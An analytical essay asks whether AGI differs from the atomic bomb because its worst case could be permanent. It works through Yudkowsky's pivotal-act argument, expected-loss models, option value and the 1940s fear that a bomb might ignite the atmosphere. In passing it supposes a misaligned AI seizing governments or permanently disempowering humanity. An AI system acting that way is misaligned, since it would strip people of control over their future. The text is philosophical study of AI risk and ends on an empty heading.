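# Recoverable and permanent harm: does the difference separate AGI from earlier technologies?

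## The proliferation argument, the objection and the criterion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work; a system that far exceeds them is a superintelligence. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would not accept. Some researchers believe that a misaligned AGI could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future, and they disagree about what the first builder of a safe AGI should do. Some argue that the builder must use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one, by force if necessary. Critics object that the same reasoning would have justified a preventive war to stop other countries from building the atomic bomb, a conclusion few people want to accept. Defenders reply that the bomb could do only limited damage, from which survivors could recover,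 while a misaligned AGI could end civilization permanently.

Many people find that reply obviously right on first hearing. It contains several claims, though, and some are much easier to defend than others.

### Why the first holder is supposed to act

The best-known source for the argument is "AGI Ruin", an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2022, by his own count twenty-one years into his work on the problem. The essay is a long list of loosely ordered points. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, a digest by another writer, puts them in an order that makes the reasoning easier to follow. In premises and a conclusion, it comes to this:

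1. The capability spreads. The leading organization gets AGI first and weaker ones follow, because computing hardware is everywhere and both hardware and software keep improving.
2. One careless use is fatal. A misaligned AI smarter than people could cause human extinction, and its makers would probably get no second attempt.
3. Agreements to abstain will not hold. Everyone in the world would have to join, and if only some groups stop, the rest carry on and progress merely slows.
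4. Weak systems cannot solve the problem. An AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop anybody else.
5. So the first careful holder of a powerful AGI must use it, in the short time before others catch up, to prevent them from building an unsafe one.

Yudkowsky calls the action in the conclusion of this proliferation argument a pivotal act, meaning a single decisive action, taken with the help of an aligned AI, that prevents anyone from building an unsafe one. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI systems. He offers it as a rough gauge of the power required and says he does not advocate it. One commenter on the digest urged its author to cut the whole passage on pivotal acts as "wildly inappropriate" for technology executives or senior officers. The author kept the passage as a key part of the essay but removed the example of burning GPUs.

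The "must" in the conclusion depends on further assumptions about how a conflict between AGIs would go. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* makes them explicit: attack beats defence, superior intelligence beats superior material resources, and an attack takes little to start. If instead several groups held AGIs of about equal strength and defence were easier than attack, a careless builder could do terrible damage without killing everyone, and the careful builders would have an alternative to striking first. So the premise that one careless use is fatal is a claim about both misaligned AI and the weakness of everyone else's defences.

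### Putting the bomb in AGI's place

The objection is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which derives from an argument's premises a conclusion that its supporters cannot accept. According to the argument, the first holder of a dangerous technology must stop others by force if the technology spreads, one careless use of it is fatal, no agreement to abstain from it will hold, and only the first holder is strong enough to stop the others. The same reasoning that leads to the pivotal act with AGI also implies that the United States, the only country with the atomic bomb in 1945, should have threatened or attacked any country that tried to build one. Most people reject that conclusion, so either one of the premises is false of the bomb or the inference is bad, in which case it is bad for AGI too.

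Bertrand Russell publicly defended a version of the conclusion about the bomb, supporting a form of preventive war in the early years after 1945, as Perkins found in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that a state would go to war over a rival's AGI, including that policymakers would probably dismiss the danger as science fiction. The paper still allows that a state might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AIs were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of self-improvement.

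The atomic version of the objection is common in forum threads. Among named writers, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson comes close to it in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. He asked the signatories of the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause in AI scaling whether their rationale would have applied to basically any new technology, such as the printing press, radio, airplanes or the Internet. He was questioning a far milder measure than a pivotal act, and he left room for an answer, writing that one actual major tragedy caused by a generative AI model might be enough to bring him round to a pause. Read that way, the objection is that anyone who wants to treat AGI as an exception has to name the feature that makes it one.

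A reductio shows that an argument fails, but not where. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), recounts enough of the atomic history to test the premises one at a time. The bomb did spread. The Soviet Union tested one four years after the war, and Bostrom thinks that without its spies it would have needed only another year or two. The premise that agreements will not hold was less accurate. When he wrote, only nine states had nuclear weapons, which he credits partly to treaties and other efforts against proliferation, and nobody had used one in an attack since Nagasaki. A critic could therefore object that the argument underrates agreements, for AGI as for the bomb, without mentioning permanent harm.

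Bostrom also credits luck. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. He imagines a history in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have sufficed. In the better version of that history, governments confiscate glass and batteries, raid private homes and execute people on the spot for possessing the materials, and many cities are still destroyed. Bostrom changes only how many people can build a bomb, not how much each bomb can destroy. This is a problem for the view that permanence explains why the real bomb did not call for extreme measures, because difficulty of manufacture seems at least as good an explanation.

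### The reply, and the two tests inside it

Defenders of the proliferation argument usually think that the same argument about the bomb fails because its premise, that one careless use is fatal, was false of the bomb but is true of AGI. Their criterion is that AGI's worst case is unbounded and irreversible, whereas the worst case of earlier technologies was bounded and recoverable. Harm is bounded if even the worst case leaves enough people and capacity for civilization to continue or for survivors to rebuild it. It is unbounded if it could extend to the loss of all humanity or its whole future, even though that loss is finite on most ways of counting. A loss is irreversible if no later effort could undo it.

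Size and recoverability are separate tests, and a harm can meet one and not the other. Bostrom mentions the inventions that let Europeans cross oceans and project force, and that destroyed indigenous civilizations in the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. That loss was irreversible, but the harm to humanity as a whole was bounded, and most of the world's population lived on.

It is harder to construct the opposite combination, an unbounded harm that is recoverable. If a harm kills everyone, nobody is left to recover, so an unbounded harm is always irreversible at its extreme. But a technology that could kill everyone might do less than that. For example, an AI might seize control of every government for a year, with the ability to kill everyone, and then fail in some way that lets people switch it off. The event would be recoverable even though the technology would fail the test of size.

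The usual term for the loss that defenders fear is existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines it as the extinction of all intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent loss of that life's prospects of achieving anything of value. His wording fits AGI a little awkwardly, because a misaligned AGI that replaced humanity would arguably be intelligent life that began on Earth. Whether replacing humanity counted as a catastrophe would then depend on whether anything the AGI went on to do had value. It is simpler to define existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

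Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three endpoints that fall under this heading:

- Extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible collapse: people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization. (A recovered civilization would not have to resemble the present one.)
- Permanent disempowerment: people have lost any meaningful influence over where civilization is heading, together with every realistic way of getting it back. They may still be alive, and even prosperous.

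Disempowerment forces a choice about what the criterion's test of size measures. The harm could be zero if measured in deaths, but nearly total if measured by how much of the future people have lost the power to shape. Disempowerment could also happen without a disaster, since institutions could hand decisions to AI systems a few at a time until nobody could take them back. Defenders who want to count this outcome as unbounded harm have to measure harm by people's lost power over the future, and then apply the same measure to every other technology they compare with AGI.

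Sienicki and Sienicki also require a separate argument for each step that would take a disaster to one of these endpoints. The harm has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and survivors have to fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. People live in widely scattered places and very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill them all.

### Necessary, sufficient, or unique to AGI

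Someone who appeals to the criterion may be making one or more of three claims. The first is that it is necessary for coercion, so nobody may use this kind of force over a technology whose worst case is bounded. The second is that it is sufficient, so an unbounded and irreversible worst case justifies the force. The third is that only AGI meets it. Defenders need the first claim to rule out such force over the bomb and the second to justify the pivotal act. They need the third because, if another technology meets the criterion, a critic can substitute it for the bomb and repeat the reductio.

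Bostrom's paper is evidence that harm need not be permanent for the argument to apply. He asks how bad things would have to be to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change, such as much more intrusive policing or a world government, and concludes that a threshold short of existential catastrophe appears sufficient. He sets it at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths, which is horrifying but bounded. A large enough nuclear war might kill that many, and the argument would then cover nuclear weapons after all.

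A defender can answer that Bostrom is discussing surveillance and governance on the assumption that they are truly necessary, and that one group should need a stronger justification to force its will on the whole world. That seems reasonable, but it is a separate moral claim that does not follow from the difference between recoverable and permanent harm.

The case for sufficiency is weaker, because a description of the worst case doesn't include its probability, and one can imagine almost any invention ending the world. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog reply to Bostrom with nearly the same title, borrows the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law" and points out how hard it is to weigh extreme but unlikely scenarios that favour more governance against equally extreme ones that favour less. The force would also have to work and be less dangerous than what it prevents, which *Pivotal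 outcomes and pivotal processes* doubts for any actor working alone. At most, then, the criterion could be sufficient when combined with a substantial probability of the worst case and a remedy that is likely to succeed.

Uniqueness is the easiest of the three to refute, since one counterexample would be enough. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the underlying danger was never specific to superintelligence. He worries about a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill, say, more than 90% of people. His candidates include an engineered virus and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognize these bacteria. He thinks superintelligence matters largely because it could find such recipes much sooner.

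However, he grants that nobody yet knows of one, and his definition covers both recoverable and permanent harm, which the criterion has to separate. If a plague killed nine people in ten, about 800 million would be left, and under the criterion the harm would be recoverable only if they could rebuild.

The same questions therefore come up for every technology that people compare with AGI, including how large the worst outcome could be (counting lost prospects as well as deaths) and whether survivors could recover. Recovery is better expressed as a probability than as a yes or no. The chance of permanence, *q*, is the probability that a given catastrophe, once it has happened, proves permanent. If a war has a 10% chance of happening and *q* is 1%, the chance of permanent loss through that war is 0.1%. If *q* is 50%, the chance is 5%.

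It also matters whether a single failure would be enough to cause permanent harm, or whether people would see smaller failures first and correct their course. Yudkowsky fears the first situation, which he calls the "first critical try". Some answers to these questions rest on physics or the historical record, and others on scenarios that nobody has been able to test, so one also has to ask how well each answer is known.

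## Why permanent loss might count for more than large loss

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everybody ranks these in the same order. Parfit asked which step is worse, the one from peace to the war that kills 99%, or the one from that war to extinction. He expected most people to pick the first step, which contains almost all the deaths. He picked the second because, as *Psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, 2018) explains, he cared most about the future that humanity would lose. If the survivors of the smaller war can rebuild, they still have that future.

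Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about most people. They replaced his wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Of the 257 British participants who saw the plain version, 213 ranked the outcomes in the expected order, and only 23% of those thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. Other participants saw altered versions, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment in the United States. The table gives the share of participants with the expected ranking who thought the step to extinction was greater.

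| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe sterilizes people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| Participants read a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Any survivors recover, and a long and far better future follows | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term. They attribute the jump from 50% to 77% in the last row to the quality of the future, but some of it may come from certainty about recovery. Participants who got the reminder read only that recovery was possible after an 80% catastrophe, whereas those who read about the better future learned that humanity does recover. In the plain version, participants had to guess how likely recovery was. Someone who thinks the survivors would never rebuild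 can share Parfit's values and still say that the step from peace to the catastrophe is worse.

The researchers also recruited people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who saw the plain version and gave the expected ranking, 24 thought the step to extinction was greater. The sample is tiny and came partly from an effective altruism newsletter, but the result suggests that people who find the criterion obvious may be relying on a valuation that most others don't share until prompted.

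### Putting recovery into the sum

A simple model separates the things that participants had to guess:

**expected loss = p × (D + q × F)**

Here *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *D* is the number of people it kills, *q* is the chance of permanence, and *F* is the number of future lives at stake. Take a war that kills 5 billion people and has a *q* of 1%, and compare it with an extinction event that kills all 8 billion and has a *q* of 100%. Suppose that the two are equally likely, so that *p* cancels out. (The 1% is only an illustration, and the evidence on recovery from nuclear war is a separate matter.)

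| Future lives at stake (F) | Loss from the war | Loss from extinction | How many times worse extinction is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 billion | 8 billion | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 6 billion | 108 billion | 18 |
| 10 trillion | 105 billion | 10,008 billion | about 95 |

Increasing *F* further does not help much. The war also carries a 1% chance (*q*) of losing the whole future, so extinction can never be more than 1/*q*, or 100, times worse than the war. If *q* were 10%, the limit would be 10, and if it were 50%, the limit would be 2. A defender of the criterion therefore has to show both that the future is vast and that *q* is low for the earlier technologies.

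Differences in *p* can also offset the greater loss from extinction. With 100 billion future lives at stake, a war 18 times as likely as the extinction event has the same expected loss, and a war 100 times as likely is worse however large *F* is.

Some much larger ratios depend on assuming that recovery is certain. Rendall quotes an estimate that a war killing 100% of people would be roughly a million times worse than one killing 99%. Schubert and colleagues cite a figure of at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives from Bostrom, who considers it conservative. Dividing that by the 7.9 billion deaths in a 99% war today gives about 1.3 million, so a ratio of that size is right if recovery is certain (*q* = 0). If *q* is 1%, the same future makes extinction only about 100 times worse.

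By the same arithmetic, whether Parfit's answer is correct depends on *q* and *F*. In the 80% version, the step from peace adds 6.4 billion deaths plus an expected loss of *q* × *F*, and the step to extinction adds the remaining 1.6 billion deaths plus (1 − *q*) × *F*. If recovery is certain, the step to extinction is worse as soon as the future would hold more than 4.8 billion lives, which is fewer than are alive now. If *q* is 50% or higher, the step from peace is worse however many lives the future would hold.

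The calculation needs adjusting for disempowerment, because *D* could be zero and people might go on being born. One option is to weight each future life by the share of its prospects that is lost. A takeover that killed nobody but permanently halved the prospects of 100 billion people would then count as a loss of 50 billion lives. Any such weight is a guess, and the comparison with war would depend heavily on it.

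All of this is expected-value reasoning, which multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, tried teaching it to Americans in 10 to 15 minutes. Afterwards, they gave preventing extinction no higher priority, relative to issues such as healthcare and education, than an untrained group did. When asked how probable extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority, the trained group gave a median answer of 20% and the untrained group 22%.

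In another of their experiments, some participants first answered that question about a risk to a city of one million people. Their median answer for human extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for other participants, but their priorities again stayed the same. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may not have applied the lesson to extinction, may already have been reasoning roughly this way, or may have fixed priorities. The results therefore don't show that people understood the model and rejected it. Some theorists do reject the model because they think no gain can compensate for a risk of ruin, which is a different argument from Parfit's.

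### Choices that close off later choices

An irreversible choice prevents people from using what they learn later, and a comparison of average outcomes can miss this loss. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published this argument in 1974, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. It gives economists a reason to worry about permanence regardless of how many future lives are at stake.

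Suppose a town can cut down an old forest now and sell the timber for $60 million. A survey due next year will show whether the trees contain a valuable medicine. There is a one in four chance that they do, which would make the standing forest worth $200 million. Otherwise, the standing forest is worth nothing. Its average value is $50 million, so a town that compares averages will cut it down today.

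But the town could wait for the survey. Three times in four the survey would find nothing and the town would sell the timber for $60 million, and one time in four the town would keep a forest worth $200 million. That averages $95 million, which is $35 million more than cutting now. This difference is the option value of waiting, and the town should wait if the delay costs less than that. If the town could restore the forest after cutting it, cutting early would not forfeit the option, because the town could still change its mind.

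The argument applies to a single forest as much as to a civilization, so it is a reason to give permanence some weight even where the harm is small. It holds only if the information arrives while the choice is still open and whoever is choosing is willing to act on it. If a neighbour is going to cut down the forest next month anyway, the town gains nothing by waiting. In the proliferation argument, a careful builder's patience is likewise useless because a careless one will go ahead.

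The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has applied option value to environmental law, points out that precautions can be irreversible too. Anyone who uses option value to argue against building AGI has to ask whether stopping it would also close off choices. And if a calculation already allows for people changing course as they learn, it includes the option value, so adding a penalty for irreversibility would count that value twice.

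Bostrom (2026) builds a model of this kind for AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He supposes that the risk of catastrophe from launching a newly built AGI is equally likely to be any of seven values, from 1% to 99%. Its developers keep making it safer, and they run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. A system's chance of failing the test equals its risk, so one with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time.

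The average of the seven values is 50%. If the developers ran such a test immediately, a pass would lower their estimate of the risk to about 20% and a fail would raise it to about 80%. They can launch early after a run of passes and hold back after a run of failures, which they could not do with a date fixed in advance. Bostrom finds that testing improves the expected outcome, though by small percentages, partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. The benefit also depends on whether the people in charge will let a failed test delay the launch.

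### How much future there is to lose

So far *F* has been an arbitrary number. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that people who think existential risk is high should expect *F* to be fairly small, since a civilization that faces high risks probably won't last long.

He starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two centuries with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the value of each century, weighted by the probability of surviving it, gives the future an expected value of *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. That is the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and of almost a thousand if it is 0.1%.

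If about 10 billion people are born each century, these futures contain 40 billion and 10 trillion lives. Extinction is then about 9 times worse than the war in the earlier comparison for someone who believes the risk is 20%, and about 95 times worse for someone who believes it is 0.1%. People who believe the risk is high therefore have less reason than people who believe it is low to treat extinction as a separate category of harm.

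Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. If the risk is 20% per century, the action raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. Survival would secure this century and an expected four more, so the action is worth 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2% per century, the chance of survival rises by only 0.2 points, but survival secures an expected 50 centuries, so the action is again worth a tenth of a century. A higher risk makes the action more likely to matter but the future less valuable, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

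More optimistic assumptions help people with a low estimate of the risk far more than they help pessimists. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries at a risk of 20% and nearly 50,000 at 0.2%. (The unit is the value of the present century.)

A pessimist's best reply is that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the later risk is only 0.01%, the same cut is worth 160. But if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the value falls back to about a tenth of a century, because humanity will probably not survive to reach the safe period.

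In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting a quick end to the danger. Appeals to growing human wisdom lack detail, and he thinks that specific improvements, such as better international cooperation, are too modest. Settlements on other planets would protect humanity well against asteroids, but a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would have little difficulty overcoming a few colonists on Mars. He gives more weight to an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety. However, consumption drives the danger in that model, whereas pessimists mostly blame new technology, and the model assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally.

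Thorstad explicitly leaves aside the possibility that AI itself might end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilization under a single entity capable of managing the risks. People who favour a pivotal act tend to hope for something similar, so he has not refuted them. But his model shows that their case depends heavily on the safety lasting. If risk stays constant in later centuries, even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century. A pivotal act that got humanity through the next few decades but left it just as exposed afterwards would be valuable, but it would not save a vast future.

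### People who will exist anyway

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Strict versions count only people who will exist whatever we choose, which makes *F* zero. Extinction is then 1.6 times as bad as the war because it kills 1.6 times as many people, and its permanence does not in itself make it worse.

Bostrom adopts this perspective in the main part of his paper on timing, and it leads him to tolerate very high risks. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's mortality rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, people can expect to live (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how much medicine improves.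 If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be about 33%.

Bostrom compares developing AGI to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and each loss is permanent. A long halt to AGI would therefore deprive people alive today of something they could never get back. When he accounts for safety research, impatience and aversion to risk, the best policy is often a pause of months or a few years once AGI is ready. He deliberately leaves future generations for other work and says the analysis alone does not support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

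Parfit's own objection to these views concerns people who do not exist yet. In *The Further Future* (1983), he imagines a community that chooses a risky energy policy because it will raise living standards for two centuries. A catastrophe then kills and injures thousands. The policy changes how people live, and so who meets whom and which children are born, so the victims would never have existed under the safer policy. If their lives were still worth living, the policy was not worse for them, and a strict person-affecting view implies that the community did nothing wrong. In a later talk, Parfit called such implications clearly false and held that the deaths are just as bad as if the same people would have existed either way.

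This is a serious problem for the strict view, but it does not justify counting all of *F*. Parfit's example is about what future people suffer, while the largest values of *F* come from counting people who would never be born. Someone can accept that we must not harm whoever comes to exist and still deny that we have any reason to bring happy people into existence. On that view, extinction would prevent lives without wronging the people who would have lived them.

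Another reply is that extinction would destroy more than future lives. Thorstad mentions unfinished projects and the end of every culture, family and art. Many people alive today care about these things and about what happens after they die, so a person-affecting view could count some of the loss. Coleman and colleagues found that the reasons their participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. The model has no term for lost progress or culture, and nobody has a good way to express either as a number of lives.

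Someone unsure which view is right might give a 10% chance to the view that all 10 trillion future lives count and a 90% chance to the view that none do. Averaging the two gives an *F* of 1 trillion, and extinction is still about 67 times worse than the war. A critic can fairly object that such averaging lets the moral theory with the biggest numbers dominate, even for someone who thinks it is probably false.

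## The 1940s fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

Critics of the proliferation argument use the atomic bomb as their example because most people assume that its worst case was limited. In 1942, some of the physicists designing the bomb were not yet sure that it was limited. At a meeting in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked his colleagues whether a single explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world. Such a reaction would have killed everyone, so the harm would have been unbounded and certain to be permanent.

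Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, and he hoped to use its heat to make light nuclei fuse, which releases far more energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei also release energy when they fuse, so the fear was that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to go and tell his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, worked through the problem and found a runaway reaction "incredibly unlikely". He described this to the science journalist John Horgan in an interview that appears in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*.

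In that 1991 interview, Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense". But in a magazine article, Bethe (1946) had described public concern about a chain reaction in air or water as "very well taken". The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan also published, suspects that Bethe had grown sick of the question and played down how much it had worried people in 1945. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

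### Balancing the energy from nitrogen

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a report called LA-602, which they finished in August 1946, a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test. How closely it follows the wartime reasoning is unclear. Its central idea is that a nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The calculation has three steps:

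1. Estimate the energy gained. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately guessed high. They gave each nucleus a target area of 2 barns (a barn is 10<sup>-24</sup> square centimetres), about its full geometric size, and assumed that every hit caused a reaction releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV).
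2. Estimate the energy lost. The products of fusion heat the surrounding nuclei, which pass some of the heat to electrons. Electrons give off radiation when nuclei deflect them. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes without keeping the gas hot.
3. Divide the loss by the gain. Konopinski and his co-authors called the result the safety factor. If it is above 1, the fire goes out.

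The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of only about 1.6. At that temperature, the air would radiate 1.6 units of energy for every unit that fusion supplied. If the rest of the calculation was right, nitrogen would have had to fuse 60% more readily than the physicists assumed, with a target area of about 3.2 barns, for the reaction to sustain itself.

That minimum occurs at a temperature of around 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, several thousand times hotter than the centre of the Sun. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that only bombs with a volume of over 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any under consideration, could heat enough air to that temperature. Even a fireball that big would also lose energy through Compton scattering, which Arthur Compton had discovered two decades earlier,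 because radiation on its way out would collide with hot electrons and carry off some of their energy.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" did not rule out "some other less simple mode of burning", and overestimating the known reactions gave no protection against one that had been missed. The paper also warned that a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

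Other physicists did that work. In 1951, before the first full test of a hydrogen bomb, Teller asked Gregory Breit's group to redo the calculation from first principles, and according to Wellerstein they reached essentially the same conclusion. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory found that igniting the oceans would require both a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the water contains.

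### Compton's "three in a million"

The figure of three in a million, often cited as the physicists' odds of igniting the atmosphere, comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. LA-602 contains no such probability. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton would let the project proceed only if calculations put the chance below three in a million, and that they put it just below.

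This is a second-hand recollection from fourteen years after the test, and later writers disagree on the number. Horgan gives it as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives it as 3 in 100,000, ten times larger, and calls the story apocryphal. Bethe said that Compton had seen neither his calculations nor Konopinski's better ones. It is also hard to see how anyone could have derived odds from a safety factor without separately judging how likely the inputs were to be wrong.

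If Buck reported him accurately, though, Compton was applying the criterion to the bomb. He told her that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". His threshold of three in a million looks strict if only the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 are counted, since it amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. If 10 trillion future lives were also at stake, the expected loss is 30 million lives, and the threshold begins to look lax.

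### The chance that the argument is wrong

In March 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe about the Navy's plan to explode an atomic bomb under water. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what might happen under such new conditions. He thought the case for running even a slight risk of total catastrophe was weak.

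The Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 gave some support to his doubt about foresight. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this hydrogen bomb as an example of a model that failed even though its makers understood the underlying theory. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They had neglected one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

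Bravo's designers were therefore wrong by a factor of about 2 to 4, while the safety factor in LA-602 got as low as 1.6. The comparison is a little unfair, since LA-602 used deliberately pessimistic inputs and no planned bomb could reach the dangerous temperature anyway. But Bravo's designers erred by leaving out a reaction, and pessimism about the other reactions does not guard against that. The designers could also learn from their mistake, which would have been impossible if the atmosphere had ignited.

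Ord and colleagues turn this worry into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then:

**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report can supply only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe given that its reasoning holds. Suppose the reported chance is one in a billion, one in a thousand such arguments has a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe when the argument is flawed is only one in a thousand. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the possibility of a mistake accounts for nearly all of the overall risk, which is about a thousand times the report's figure.

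Ord and colleagues think the rate of flawed arguments may be higher than one in a thousand. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

The same formula can be tried on the Trinity test. A physicist who gave the ignition calculation a 1% chance of being seriously wrong, and the bomb a one in a thousand chance of igniting the air in that case, would have faced a risk of at least one in 100,000. That is about three times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton, however small a number the calculation itself produced. (Both inputs are invented for the example.)

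Ord and colleagues developed the formula for particle colliders, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that a collider might create a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The standard reassurance is that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York, one influential analysis of this kind put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. If each of its roughly 30 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far larger than the estimated risk.

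In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and got an even lower risk, under one in a trillion per year.

A safety case is more reliable when it combines arguments that don't share assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano did something like this in 2008 for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers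 can still see. They gave no odds in their paper, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at a conference of a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup>. Under the formula, such a number is almost no guide to the overall risk, because the chance of a flaw in the reasoning is bound to be far larger.

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. Teller's question was different because he had proposed a specific mechanism that people could check.

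### A feared harm and a possible one

As far as anyone knew when Teller raised the question, the bomb met the criterion. Defenders of the criterion can point out that ignition was never physically possible, so the bomb's real worst case was always bounded, but the physicists had to do the calculation to find that out. People who apply the criterion to AGI are in the position the physicists were in before the calculation, judging a technology by a harm they fear but have not seen.

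If the fear of ignition had been enough to justify force, it would have justified force against anyone who tried to test a bomb, including the United States. Ignition would have been equally fatal whoever caused it, whereas the dangers behind the later proposals for preventive war depended on who held the bomb. The calculation removed this reason for force by lowering the probability of ignition, though the feared harm remained just as large. So the criterion cannot separate AGI from the bomb of 1942 unless its defenders also show that the catastrophe they fear from AGI has a substantial probability.

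### A Compton constant for AI

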